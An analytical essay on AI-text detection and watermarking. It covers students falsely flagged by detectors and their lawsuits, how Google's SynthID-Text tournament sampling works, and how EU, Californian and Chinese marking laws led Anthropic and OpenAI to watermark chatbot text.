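In May 2023 an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce asked ChatGPT, rather than a classifier, whether it had written his students' final assignments. ChatGPT can't recognise its own writing, but it answered confidently that it had written many of them, and the instructor withheld grades from students who were about to graduate. The university later cleared several of the students.

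Accused students usually clear themselves with records of their work. William Quarterman, a student at the University of California, Davis, defended himself with the edit history of his Google document after GPTZero flagged him in 2023, according to GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026). ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet* describes a student who had spent eight weeks on a legal brief and got the case dismissed by producing drafts and feedback. People who write in one sitting or delete their drafts don't have this defence. Some students win only on appeal. *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (Wallace, 2026), published in October, reports the case of a University of Houston-Downtown student who had received an F before winning on appeal.

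In November 2024, Turnitin gave an AI score of 100% to a history essay by Orion Newby, an autistic freshman at Adelphi University in New York. He denied using AI to write it, and two other detectors his parents tried classified it as human-written. Adelphi kept the finding on his record and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. His family sued, and 14 months after the accusation the judge in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026) annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear his record. The penalty was slight, so the lawsuit suggests how much a mark of dishonesty matters to a student.

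The judge objected that the professor had since undermined his own accusation in an email, that Newby had no adviser, and that the official who issued the finding also decided the appeal. She did not rule that Turnitin was inaccurate, and she faulted Adelphi for ignoring the parents' detector results, so she treated detectors as evidence that could help either side. Conflicting results are common. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that Pangram and GPTZero disagreed on 118 of 1,000 newspaper articles.

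Other students have lost in court. The University of Minnesota expelled Haishan Yang, a doctoral student, after GPTZero flagged his exam and faculty members judged that he had used AI on it. A state appeals court upheld the expulsion in February 2026, and a federal court dismissed his separate suit. A lawsuit doesn't prove that a flag was false. Courts mostly ask whether the school followed a fair procedure, and they often don't decide whether the student used AI.

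Students who sue to restore their reputation may also have to attach their names to the accusation publicly. A court refused to let Thierry Rignol, an executive MBA student at Yale, sue anonymously, and Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) reports that a student at Michigan can't use a pseudonym either.

### Who has had to answer for detector errors

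Most of the legal risk so far has fallen on schools. GradPilot, which offers students an AI check for their essays, had listed six American lawsuits by mid-2026, all against schools, universities or their staff. It counted one win for a student, two for schools and three undecided cases.

The grounds vary. Newby argued that Adelphi had acted arbitrarily and broken its own rules. Rignol, a French national whose exam GPTZero flagged, accuses Yale of breach of contract and discrimination by national origin. He also says the university pushed him towards a false confession (Sever, 2026, *When the Algorithm Is Wrong*). The Michigan student alleges disability discrimination under two federal laws (El-Yaouti, 2026, *University of Michigan Student Sues, Claims AI Accusations Stemmed From Disability*). She says her instructor gave an AI system her outline and treated the similarity between its text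 and hers as proof. In California, a father claims that Turnitin flagged boys in his son's class far more often than girls.

Sever, a lawyer, warns that schools risk significant liability if they treat a detector's result as conclusive. The decided cases support this warning, since the schools that won had also relied on human judgment.

A detector vendor, Workado, has also faced a penalty, but for its advertising. It claimed that its detector was 98% accurate. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), independent testing put the accuracy at 53% on general text, little better than a coin toss if half the texts are AI-written. The complaint alleged that Workado had trained the detector to classify only academic writing. The FTC's final order, which it approved unanimously in 2025, bars Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence and requires it to notify customers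 and report on its compliance. The order protects people who buy a detector but does not directly help students who were wrongly flagged.

None of the six lawsuits names an AI lab as a defendant, and neither those lawsuits nor the Workado case held a lab responsible for a detector's error. GradPilot tracks only American disputes over academic misconduct, so there may have been other attempts to hold a lab responsible. OpenAI would have been hard to pursue in a case like Workado's, because it published the classifier's 26% and 9% rates at launch and told people not to rely on the results. A student suing OpenAI would also face the problem that the school chose the punishment. On this evidence, fear of legal liability is a weak explanation for withholding a detector.

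Damage to reputation is a stronger reason to hesitate than legal risk, because vendors have lost business without losing in court. GradPilot reports that more than 1,100 people signed a petition at the University at Buffalo to switch off Turnitin's detector after it wrongly flagged a graduate student, and that Vanderbilt and the University of Waterloo are among the universities that have disabled or downgraded AI detection. The risk is greater for OpenAI because many of the accused students would be its own customers, and 69% of the ChatGPT users it surveyed in 2023 already expected false accusations.

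OpenAI's name could also make each error more harmful. A teacher might doubt a score from an unfamiliar website but accept one from the company that makes ChatGPT. That is a good ethical reason to hold an official detector to a higher standard than other detectors.

### What fills the gap

The usual objection to AI companies withholding their detectors is that teachers then use whatever else they can find. Some of those tools are much worse, as Workado's was. Jabarian and Imas tested an open-source detector trained on the output of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and it wrongly flagged 95% of human-written passages at a standard threshold. Other tools are hard to check. Turnitin said that its service wrongly flagged 4% of sentences but declined to let reporters test it for Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?*, whereas OpenAI at least published its classifier's failings.

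The reply fails as an argument against withdrawing the classifier, because other companies had the data and skill to build style-based detectors, and the best of theirs are now far more accurate than OpenAI's was. Leaving the classifier online would only have given teachers another bad option. The reply is much stronger for watermarks, because no outside company has the secret key it would need to replace a detector that OpenAI withholds. Even when watermark detectors for chatbot text arrived in 2026, the companies restricted access to them.

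Without a detector, people still judge whether a text is AI-written. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate up to 100 essays each, half of them AI-written according to GPTZero. Of the essays the officers thought were more likely AI than human, GPTZero classified about a third as something other than AI-written. The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for quality. The programme ran no detection software and had no system for investigating suspected AI use, so an applicant who lost marks to a wrong guess would have had no flag to challenge.

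## Google's watermark in Gemini text

On 14 May 2024, Google announced that it was extending SynthID to text its Gemini chatbot writes in the app and on the web. OpenAI had a finished watermark at the time but was not using it. No law required Google to watermark this text. Article 50 did not apply until August 2026, and the White House commitments covered only audio and visual content. Google had been marking some AI images since August 2023, so it already had a watermarking programme to build on.

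Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) notes that thorough rewriting or translation could greatly reduce the detector's confidence. The watermark was also less effective when the wording of an answer could barely vary, as when a user asked for a capital city or a Wordsworth poem. In August 2024, OpenAI gave translation and rewording as reasons for not releasing its own watermark. Google used its watermark in Gemini despite these weaknesses, so they alone can't explain OpenAI's delay.

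Dathathri and colleagues described the method in full in *Nature* in October 2024. To their knowledge, Gemini's watermark was the first of its kind deployed at scale. Google also released the code. According to *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026), the licence is Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use and modify the software, and the code became part of Transformers, a popular library for running language models. Anthropic later chose a version of the method for Claude. But Google kept Gemini's secret keys, so outsiders can use the free detector only on text from models they run with their own keys.

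### How tournament sampling works

Aaronson's rule compares all the candidates for the next token in a single calculation. SynthID-Text holds a knockout tournament instead:

1. The software combines the secret key with the previous four tokens to produce a random seed.
2. The seed gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round. A token's score in one round has no bearing on its score in the next.
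3. The software draws 2^m candidates using the model's probabilities, where m is the number of rounds. A probable token may come up several times.
4. It pairs the candidates at random. The one with the higher score for that round advances, and a coin toss settles ties.
5. It pairs the winners again and compares their scores for the next round. When one candidate is left, the software writes it.

Suppose the model is finishing a sentence about cold weather, and gives "grey" a probability of 50%, "overcast" 30% and "wet" 20%. A tournament with two rounds needs four candidates. The software happens to draw "grey", "overcast", "grey" again and "wet", and the seed gives these scores:

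| Word | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| grey | 0 | 0 |
| overcast | 1 | 1 |
| wet | 0 | 1 |

In the first round, "overcast" beats one "grey" by 1 to 0. The other "grey" ties with "wet" at 0 and wins the coin toss. In the final, "overcast" beats "grey" by 1 to 0, so the software writes "overcast".

A different draw might have produced another winner, since "overcast" can't win if it isn't among the four. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives a formula for what each round does to a word's chances:

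new probability = p × (1 + g − r)

where p is the word's probability before the round, g is its score, and r is the combined probability of all the words that score 1. In the first round "overcast" goes from 0.30 to 0.30 × (1 + 1 − 0.30) = 0.51, while "wet" falls to 0.14. In the second round both score 1, so r is 0.65 and "overcast" rises to 0.51 × 1.35, or about 0.69. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, which would take more than a billion draws for every token. Software can avoid this by calculating the probabilities directly.

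### The non-distorting setting

These scores raised the chance of "overcast" from 30% to 69%, but other preceding words would have produced other scores, and the effects cancel out on average. The two-word example used earlier for Aaronson's rule shows how. "Grey" has a probability of 75% and "overcast" 25%, and there is one round with two candidates. Four combinations of scores are equally likely:

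- Both words score 0, or both score 1. A coin toss decides, and "overcast" keeps its 25% chance in each case.
- Only "overcast" scores 1. It wins if at least one of the two draws is "overcast", which has a probability of 1 − 0.75², or 43.75%.
- Only "grey" scores 1. "Overcast" wins only if both draws are "overcast", which has a probability of 0.25², or 6.25%.

The average of 25, 25, 43.75 and 6.25 is 25, exactly the model's own figure.

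Dathathri and colleagues prove that this holds whenever each match has exactly two candidates, the setting Gemini uses. Larger matches make the watermark stronger but distort the model's choices. With three candidates per match, the average for "overcast" in this example rises to 27.3%.

The cancelling also depends on fresh scores. If the same four tokens recur in a reply, the seed favours the same words again, and the model can get stuck in a loop. The software therefore draws the next token without the watermark whenever a context repeats. In most of the experiments, it checked for repeats only within a single reply, so separate answers to the same question became somewhat less varied. Aaronson's rule also reduces variety, but the tournament reduced it less for the same level of detection.

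### Reading the mark

The simplest detector recomputes the scores of a text's tokens and averages them. With 30 rounds, a 200-token text has 6,000 scores, and about 3,000 of them should be 1 if the text was written without the key. A count of 3,120 is 3.1 standard deviations higher, and about one in a thousand unmarked texts would score that high. Later rounds add less evidence than early ones because the surviving candidates are often copies of the same word.

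In tests on open models, this watermark was easier to detect than Aaronson's in texts of the same length. The advantage was larger when the model had fewer likely options for the next word. This is useful because more advanced models tend to have fewer likely options.

The detector that performed best in the *Nature* paper learns from examples of marked and unmarked text. *TextSeal* objects that a trained detector like this can't guarantee a limit on false positives, which legal or regulatory use requires. That is a good reason not to use this detector in disciplinary hearings, but it doesn't count against the watermark itself, because Dathathri and colleagues also describe simpler scores that allow such a guarantee.

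Chatbot companies also care about speed. On Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google, the tournament increased the time per token from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds, or 0.57%. The researchers adapted the tournament to work with speculative sampling, a common way to speed up chatbots in which a small model proposes several tokens and a large one checks them.

### What the live experiment measured

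Google tested the watermark on Gemini's users before adopting it. The company sent a random fraction of queries to a watermarked version of the model and an equal number to the ordinary version, then compared the ratings for about 20 million replies. The watermarked version's thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher and its thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

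Dathathri and colleagues also ran a smaller, controlled test. Raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers from Gemma 7B to 3,000 questions, side by side, for grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness and overall quality. The raters had no significant preference on any of the five criteria.

An informal quiz from September 2026 also suggests that readers can barely detect the watermark. Goedecke's *Readers can't identify watermarked AI text* describes showing people three answers to each of ten questions and asking which one carried a SynthID-Text watermark. After about 4,700 responses, the mean score was 3.44, compared with 3.33 expected from guessing. With so many responses, the difference is too large to attribute to luck, but Goedecke suspects it came from people who chose the first option every time, which would have earned them 4. Even if some readers did notice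 something, it raised the average score by only about a tenth of a point out of ten.

These results counter the old worry, shared by some OpenAI staff, that a watermark would make a chatbot write worse. They are much weaker evidence on whether a watermark would drive users away. The Gemini experiment compared ratings of individual replies, and nothing in the paper suggests that users knew which replies were marked. Google also randomised queries rather than people, so the same person could receive both marked and unmarked replies, and the experiment couldn't have linked anyone's decision to leave Gemini to the watermark.

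To test whether a watermark drives users away, a company would keep each account on one version for several months, tell one group that others could identify their text as AI-generated, and count how many people left or used the product less. OpenAI's 2023 survey came closer to measuring this, but it recorded only what people said they would do.

### Why Google could go first

Google's announcement and the *Nature* paper explain what the watermark is for, but not why Google was willing to act before its rivals. The best-supported explanation is that hardly anyone could use the detector. When Google launched a checking portal in May 2025, it invited journalists, media professionals and researchers to join a waitlist (*SynthID Detector*). *Google's SynthID is the latest tool for catching AI-made content* (Thomson, Doyuran and Burgess, 2025) confirms that the portal was open only to early testers.

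The restriction on who could use the detector is documented, but its influence on Google's decision to watermark Gemini's text is an inference. The inference is plausible because students had little reason to leave Gemini over a watermark that no teacher could detect. The restriction also protected people from false accusations and Google from blame for them. OpenAI could have done the same by watermarking ChatGPT's text first and deciding later who should have the detector. But the public benefits very little from a watermark until someone outside the company can check for it.

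Low publicity is a weaker explanation for why users stayed. Google announced the watermark on its own site, Axios' *Google devises new watermark for AI-made text* (2024) covered it the same day, and the method later appeared in a well-known scientific journal. Still, most users may never have heard of it. In August 2026 a developer asked on Google's forum, in the thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, whether the watermark also covered text from the Gemini API, the service that other companies use to build Gemini into their products. A Google representative said it did not, then corrected the answer to say that it did. If Google's own representative could get this wrong, ordinary users were probably not well informed. It is again an inference that they stayed because they didn't know about the watermark.

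Google's 2024 announcement of the watermark covered the Gemini app and website, and Google says it doesn't publish when it began marking text from each model. Text from the API may have carried the watermark for years, or only since shortly before the EU rules applied, so the credit Google can claim for acting early is limited.

Google's other products may have made the risk of losing Gemini users easier to accept. Someone who gives up Gemini may well keep using Google Search and Chrome, whereas OpenAI depended much more heavily on ChatGPT. This is entirely inference, and competition could have had the opposite effect. Google was trying to win users from ChatGPT in 2024, so it had good reason to avoid anything that might discourage them from switching.

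Google could also benefit from recognising its own output. Language models can get worse when trained on text from other models, a problem called model collapse. Mind Matters' *Hidden watermarks may help detect AI-written texts*, which summarises a news report in *Nature*, mentions preventing this as one use of the watermark. Dathathri and colleagues write that identifying AI text is critical for safe and responsible use, and the four works they cite for this claim are all about training on model-generated data. Ilia Shumailov, who co-wrote the paper, is the lead author of the best known of the four.

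Google's researchers knew the watermark could help filter Gemini's text out of training data, but no document shows that this was why Google launched it. This use is consistent with keeping the detector private, since Google can do the filtering with its own key and needs no public tool. The benefit is limited because Gemini's key can't identify text from ChatGPT or any other model.

### Who can check Gemini's text now

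Google opened the SynthID Detector to everyone in October 2026, but it doesn't check text. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, lists 20 accepted file formats, all for images, video or audio, and notes that the terms ban automated bulk checks. The version for early testers accepted text in 2025, but by August 2026, when the portal still had a waitlist, it accepted only images, video and audio. The checking tool in the Gemini app doesn't check text either, according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*.

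Google confirmed in the forum thread that by November 2026 there was still no public or self-service way to check text from the Gemini API for the watermark. It was testing an invitation-only detection service for cloud customers, but the service worked only on images. Support for text was in development, with no release date.

The closed detector has become a problem for some of Google's customers. The developer who started the thread runs a small game in the EU with scenes written by Gemini and has to show that the text carries a machine-readable mark. Another developer pointed out that the European Commission's guidelines let businesses rely on the model provider's watermark but also call for a way to detect it. Google referred them to its general transparency documents and could not offer a way to test the text themselves.

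## Laws that require AI output to be marked

A law that requires AI output to be marked can change a company's decision about whether to mark its output. The law also applies to the company's rivals, so users who dislike marks have fewer unmarked products to switch to, and it penalizes companies that don't comply.

A marking law threatens companies with fines and reduces the revenue they lose by marking, because their rivals must mark too. These two effects reinforce each other. Suppose a company has a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, including €2 billion from the EU. If it alone marks its output there and loses 5% of its EU revenue (an invented figure), marking costs it €100 million a year. If it doesn't mark, it risks a fine under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €300 million. Marking then makes financial sense only if the company sees at least a one in three chance of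 the maximum fine. If all its rivals mark as well and the loss shrinks to 0.5% (also invented), marking costs €10 million, and a one in thirty chance is enough. A law that covers rivals can therefore work even when companies expect little enforcement.

The EU, California and China all have laws in force that require AI output to be marked. In practice, only the EU's law requires a chatbot's reply to carry a watermark in the text itself.

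### Article 50 of the AI Act

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act applies to providers, meaning those who develop a generative AI system, or have one developed, and offer it in the EU under their own name. They must put machine-readable marks on the system's text, images, audio and video, and make sure others can detect that AI made or altered the content. The duty also covers free services and companies based outside the EU.

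In its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the European Commission interprets this paragraph to mean that a provider has not complied if it marks its output but offers no way to detect the mark. Under that interpretation, Gemini's text watermark, which outsiders still couldn't check in November 2026, would not be enough on its own. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

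Marks and detectors together must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. A reliable system identifies the provider's content accurately under normal conditions, and a robust one still does so after people edit or attack the content. An interoperable one works alongside other companies' marks. Effectiveness is broader and means that people can tell the provider's AI content from everything else. Providers must meet these requirements only "as far as this is technically feasible". The Commission treats feasibility as objective, so a company can't cite its own shortage of engineers as an excuse, but it doesn't have to use a method that isn't available yet.

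Article 50 exempts AI systems to the extent that they only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied. The Commission's examples include correcting grammar, lightly polishing style and translating. Summaries need marks, as do rewrites that change a text's style, structure and meaning. The Commission also excludes source code, very short outputs such as captions, and the reasoning a model produces before its answer.

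These exemptions partly answer OpenAI's worry about non-native speakers who use AI as a writing aid. But companies may still mark exempt text. The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026) explains that a watermark applied by the model can't show whether the model wrote a full draft or only corrected a comma. Anthropic marks Claude's translations, although the Commission's guidelines would let it leave them unmarked.

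The Next Web also sees a contradiction with another part of Article 50. A publisher must tell readers when AI wrote a text meant to inform the public on a matter of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. An article written entirely by AI can therefore appear without a label, while an email that Claude translated carries a hidden mark. But the label is meant to inform readers directly, while the hidden mark is meant to let someone with a detector check a text, including one that needed no label.

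A provider that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two, so a firm with a turnover of €2 million could pay at most €60,000. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises systems whose provider also built the underlying model, such as ChatGPT and Claude. National authorities supervise most others, and anyone can file a complaint.

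The AI Act's marking rules took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December. For those four months, the law partly recreated the first-mover problem, because a company with a new system had to mark its output at once while a rival with an older one could wait. In August The Next Web described Anthropic as the one lab "carrying the friction alone", although Gemini's text had carried a watermark since 2024. OpenAI began marking text in October.

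### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 50 doesn't name a marking method. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, specifies methods for companies that choose to sign it. Signatories must mark images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs with at least signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Chat text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark in the words.

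Signatories must also try to preserve the metadata on files that users upload and tell users not to remove it. They must not offer tools for removing marks, but companies that sell humanizers have no reason to make that promise.

Detectors must be free, except that a signatory with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make a very large number of requests if the detector is expensive to run. Even then, it may not charge regulators, journalists, researchers or schools. The detector must show whether a result comes from metadata or a watermark, and the company must delete the submitted content immediately afterwards.

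Because watermarks in chat text are less reliable, the Code makes an exception for them and lets a signatory keep the detector from the general public until better methods become standard. The signatory must still give access to verified experts with a legitimate need, including educational organisations. Schools can therefore get the detector, even though a wrong or misread result could do the most damage there. The signatory can attach safeguards to a school's access, and how strict these are matters a lot to students.

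Someone who wants to check whether a picture is AI-generated may have to try each company's detector in turn. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make this easier. They can add a public signpost to their content showing which detector to use, run a shared detector, or adopt a common method for passing queries between detectors.

The Code sets no maximum error rate. Signatories must demonstrate low error rates on varied content, but they use their own tests until recognised benchmarks exist. Nemecek and colleagues warn that without shared benchmarks a company can adopt a weak watermark and still claim to follow the law. This would be the least risky way to comply for a company afraid of losing users, because a watermark that rarely survives editing exposes few of them.

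### Who signed

Companies that don't sign still have to obey Article 50. They must show that their own methods are adequate, and the European Commission warns that national authorities will each make their own assessment. Signatories can expect fewer requests for information, and authorities may count adherence in their favour when setting a fine.

According to the European Commission's list (2026), 103 organisations had signed the part of the Code for providers by 18 November 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. The list does not include xAI, Amazon, Apple, Adobe, Midjourney, ElevenLabs, TikTok, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

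Some of the companies that haven't signed the Code may mark their output anyway. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Massin (2026) names Apple and ElevenLabs among the companies working with Google to spread SynthID. But authorities can't simply hold non-signatories to the Code's measures, and Article 50 is much vaguer than the Code.

The signatures largely remove the option that ChatGPT users had in mind in OpenAI's 2023 survey, which was a rival without a watermark. Someone in the EU who dislikes ChatGPT's watermark can't avoid watermarks by switching to Claude or Gemini. They could still try xAI's Grok or DeepSeek, whose developers must follow Article 50 but have not signed up to the Code's text watermark.

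### California's law and the bill that failed

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) became law in September 2024. It applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users and are publicly accessible in the state. These companies must embed hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, let users add a visible label, and provide a free public detector. The Act doesn't cover text, so it gave OpenAI no legal reason to watermark ChatGPT's replies.

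Hidden disclosures must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. Nemecek and colleagues object that this wording doesn't define how much editing a mark has to survive.

The Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but a second law, AB 853, moved the date to 2 August, when the EU rules also began to apply. The delay meant that companies could prepare for one deadline instead of two. It also gave them seven more months in which California did not require them to mark AI output.

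A company that breaks the California law faces a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A violation that continued for a year would cost about $1.8 million, far less than the EU could fine a large company. Early compliance was uneven, and Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, and the human rights group WITNESS found no dedicated public detector at seven of the 13 providers they examined.

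A stricter California bill, AB 3211, failed in 2024. It would also have required large online platforms to label AI content. The state Assembly passed it 62 to 0, but the session ended in August without a final vote in the Senate. OpenAI, Microsoft and Adobe supported the amended bill, though a software trade group had objected earlier. Buffy Wicks, the Assembly member who wrote it, later wrote AB 853, which revived some of the platforms' duties, starting in 2027.

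### China's labelling measures

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025, eleven months before the EU rules. AI services must give users a visible notice that content is AI-made and put a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the service. When someone copies text from a chatbot, the hidden label is lost because the metadata isn't copied with the text. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them.

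Users can ask for content without the visible notice if they accept responsibility for labelling it. The service must then keep a record for at least six months, which could help authorities trace someone who conceals AI use. The EU approach protects privacy better, because the European Commission says marking and detection should not process information about the content's creator.

China also requires platforms to check uploaded files for the hidden label and tell viewers what they find. If the label is missing but the platform detects signs of AI, it must warn viewers that the content may be AI-made. The European Commission only encourages platforms to preserve marks and help people identify them. An EU company can therefore meet its duty to mark a picture even if no platform ever checks for the mark.

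WeChat and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, added labelling features when China's measures took effect. The measures changed products, but the companies' announcements don't show how much AI content carries a label. Nemecek and colleagues write that enforcement is uneven even under China's earlier rules on synthetic media, which are similarly prescriptive.

### What companies asked for

Large AI companies have generally supported marking rules while asking for flexibility in how to meet them. OpenAI welcomed the final Code the day after it was published, in *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026), but wanted its implementation to be "flexible enough to reflect the limitations of current techniques". OpenAI described its marks on images in detail there and did not mention a text watermark.

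Google signed in July. Massin, who runs Google's government affairs with the EU institutions, warned that more regulatory complexity could harm Europe's competitiveness and that overlapping labels could confuse people. The complaint about labels concerns what readers see, so it is weak evidence that Google opposed hidden marks. Google may benefit from a rule requiring hidden marks, because OpenAI and other companies already use its SynthID watermark.

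In the California hearings on AB 853, industry representatives argued that provenance data "may degrade or be lost for benign technical reasons", such as compression. Nemecek and colleagues tested watermarks against ordinary edits, and their results support this argument only for text and audio. Detectors found just 1 of 20 text and audio watermarks after edits such as paraphrasing a text or changing the speed of a recording. They found 19 of 20 image and video watermarks after compression, added noise or a change of speed. The test used only five original samples of each medium, but the gap is large. For images, at least, a company can answer much of the objection by using a watermark as well as metadata.

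The Code also became less demanding in several places as the experts revised it. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the drafts, reports that the first version required companies to log their output or store digital fingerprints of it "where necessary". The final Code makes both optional. The second draft required a publicly readable watermark for images, audio and video. This later became one of several ways to make detectors interoperable, though the interoperability duty became stricter. Most of these changes suit AI companies, but they don't prove that company lobbying succeeded, because civil society groups and academics also took part in the drafting.

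OpenAI's support for the Code, like its support for AB 3211, fits the first-mover explanation. However, public support takes little effort. OpenAI could have started marking text in June, when it endorsed the Code, but it waited until October.

### Models that anyone can run

The largest gap in these laws is open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A chatbot company usually adds a text watermark in the software that picks each word. Someone who runs a downloaded model controls that software and can leave the watermark out. The Next Web calls watermarking close to unenforceable for such models.

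Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of complete AI systems to mark their output, and open-source systems aren't exempt. A company that builds a public chatbot on an open-weight model therefore has to mark what the chatbot generates. Developers who only publish a model don't have this duty, though the European Commission encourages them to build in a watermark. The authorities are also unlikely to check what a person generates on a computer at home.

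A developer could instead build the watermark into the model's parameters. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (Souverain, 2025) describes two ways to do this. The developer can train the model to imitate another model that writes watermarked text, so that it learns the same slight preferences for certain words. Or the developer can add small random numbers to some of the parameters and keep those numbers as a secret key for detecting the model's text. These watermarks may survive compression and further training better than marks in the surrounding software. Souverain found that no text watermark yet met all four EU requirements, and recommends more research on watermarks built into the parameters.

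Unmarked open-weight models are a bigger problem for catching cheats than for competition between chatbots. A determined student can run one, but this takes more effort than switching from ChatGPT to Claude. If most users won't make that effort, the law still protects OpenAI from losing many of them. That protection would weaken if websites outside the EU offered equally good, easy-to-use unmarked models, because European authorities would struggle to fine their operators.

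### Removal, cost and misuse

Critics of marking laws also object that marks are easy to remove. The European Commission lists paraphrasing and repeated translation among the typical operations that marks should withstand. When OpenAI explained in 2024 why it was withholding the ChatGPT watermark, it named translation and rewording by another AI model among the watermark's weak points. Here too, the Code requires only what is technically feasible, so a company can probably comply by using a text watermark that a thorough paraphrase destroys. But providers must adapt as methods improve, so a watermark that is acceptable in 2026 may not be a few years later.

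Small firms have fewer people to build and test marks, and the EU rules, unlike California's, have no size threshold. The Code lets small firms use their model supplier's mark and detector, and it allows them lighter paperwork. About half of its signatories, counting both providers and publishers, are small and recent companies. A small firm that relies on its supplier's solution is still legally responsible if that solution is inadequate. The game developer who couldn't test Gemini's text for a watermark faced this problem.

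California's law exempts any system with a million monthly users or fewer. People who want unmarked images can therefore turn to smaller services, which gives those services an advantage over the large ones. The EU rules have no such exemption, but authorities may have neither the time nor the interest to pursue every small provider.

Someone could also forge a mark. Souverain gives the example of an attacker who imitates a model's watermark to make antisemitic text appear to come from its developer. A company that watermarks its output therefore risks blame for text it never produced, which is a fair reason to be cautious about opening detectors to everyone. The Code requires signatories to test whether their systems detect forged or altered marks, and encourages them to limit how often anyone can query a detector, since repeated queries help forgers.

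### Proposals for stronger rules

Nemecek and colleagues propose adding shared technical standards, independent audits and penalties tied to the results. One of their models is the American system for encryption products, in which accredited private laboratories test each product against a common standard, a government agency validates the results, and approved products go on a public register that affects what the government can buy. For watermarks, a laboratory would edit marked content in agreed ways, then measure how often the detector still found the mark and how often it flagged unmarked content.

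If regulators set the tests and the pass mark, a company could no longer choose a weak watermark and a test that suits it. Regulators would need to agree on the tests before setting a pass mark, and Nemecek and colleagues argue that existing research benchmarks for text, images and audio offer a starting point. Text is a harder problem because, if no watermark survives paraphrasing, regulators will have to set a low pass mark or accept that every company fails.

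Alistair Knott and colleagues had earlier proposed making a reliable detector a condition of releasing a model to the public. One of those colleagues, Dino Pedreschi, later became a vice-chair of the group that drafted the Code's rules for providers. The Code contains a voluntary version of the proposal, encouraging model developers to supply detectors before their models go on the market.

A binding version would apply to the developer of an open-weight model as well as to companies that build chatbots on it. The developer would need a detector that works even when users leave out the watermark. Detectors that look for traces of AI rather than a mark could in principle do this, but the Code's drafters judged them too immature to meet the EU requirements. Strict enforcement might therefore keep open-weight models off the market. If regulators accepted weaker detectors, more people could be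 falsely accused of using AI.

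## Claude and ChatGPT text after the EU rules took effect

Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the Code of Practice, and both began watermarking text because Article 50 requires it. Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide, and customers can't turn the watermark off. OpenAI marks ChatGPT's text by default only in the EU. A company that expects watermarks to drive users away has an obvious reason to mark text for as few users as the law allows. Anthropic took the greater risk of losing customers, and some of them canceled.

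### Anthropic's worldwide watermark

Anthropic disclosed its plans to watermark Claude's text in the week of 10 August 2026 by updating a help page. Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm, took the lack of a product announcement as a sign that the watermark was for compliance. At first the page didn't explain how Anthropic would mark text. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), a technology blog post, recalls an early guess that Claude would insert invisible characters. On 14 August Anthropic explained that it was using a version of SynthID-Text, which adds nothing to the text and marks it only through the choice of words.

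The watermark applies to text from the Claude chatbot, the programming tool Claude Code and the API, including text that customers obtain through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic wrote that it was marking text worldwide because it did not yet have a "durable way to scope it by region", and that it would keep looking at other approaches. It did not explain why a regional limit was hard. One likely reason is that much of Claude's text passes through other companies' products. If a firm in Texas uses the API to write to a customer in Spain, Anthropic receives a request from Texas and may never learn that the text is going to Spain. Mike Masnick, who criticises the watermark in Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), thinks Anthropic went further than the law requires, but for more understandable reasons than some critics suggest.

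Anthropic added watermarks to its models in stages. It promised that models launched on or after 2 August would have them from the first day. Older models would follow over the coming months, since the law gave them until 2 December. In early November, four older models still appeared to lack a text watermark in Anthropic's published table. By early December, the table listed 19 models, all with text watermarks, including Opus 3 from 2024. Anthropic warns that the watermark may be unreliable on six of the older models if a developer changes the settings that control how random the word choices are.

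### The users who cancelled

Business Insider reported on 14 August that dozens of people had posted on X about cancelling Claude because of the watermark. Four people told its reporters they had cancelled, and some shared their confirmations, according to Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026).

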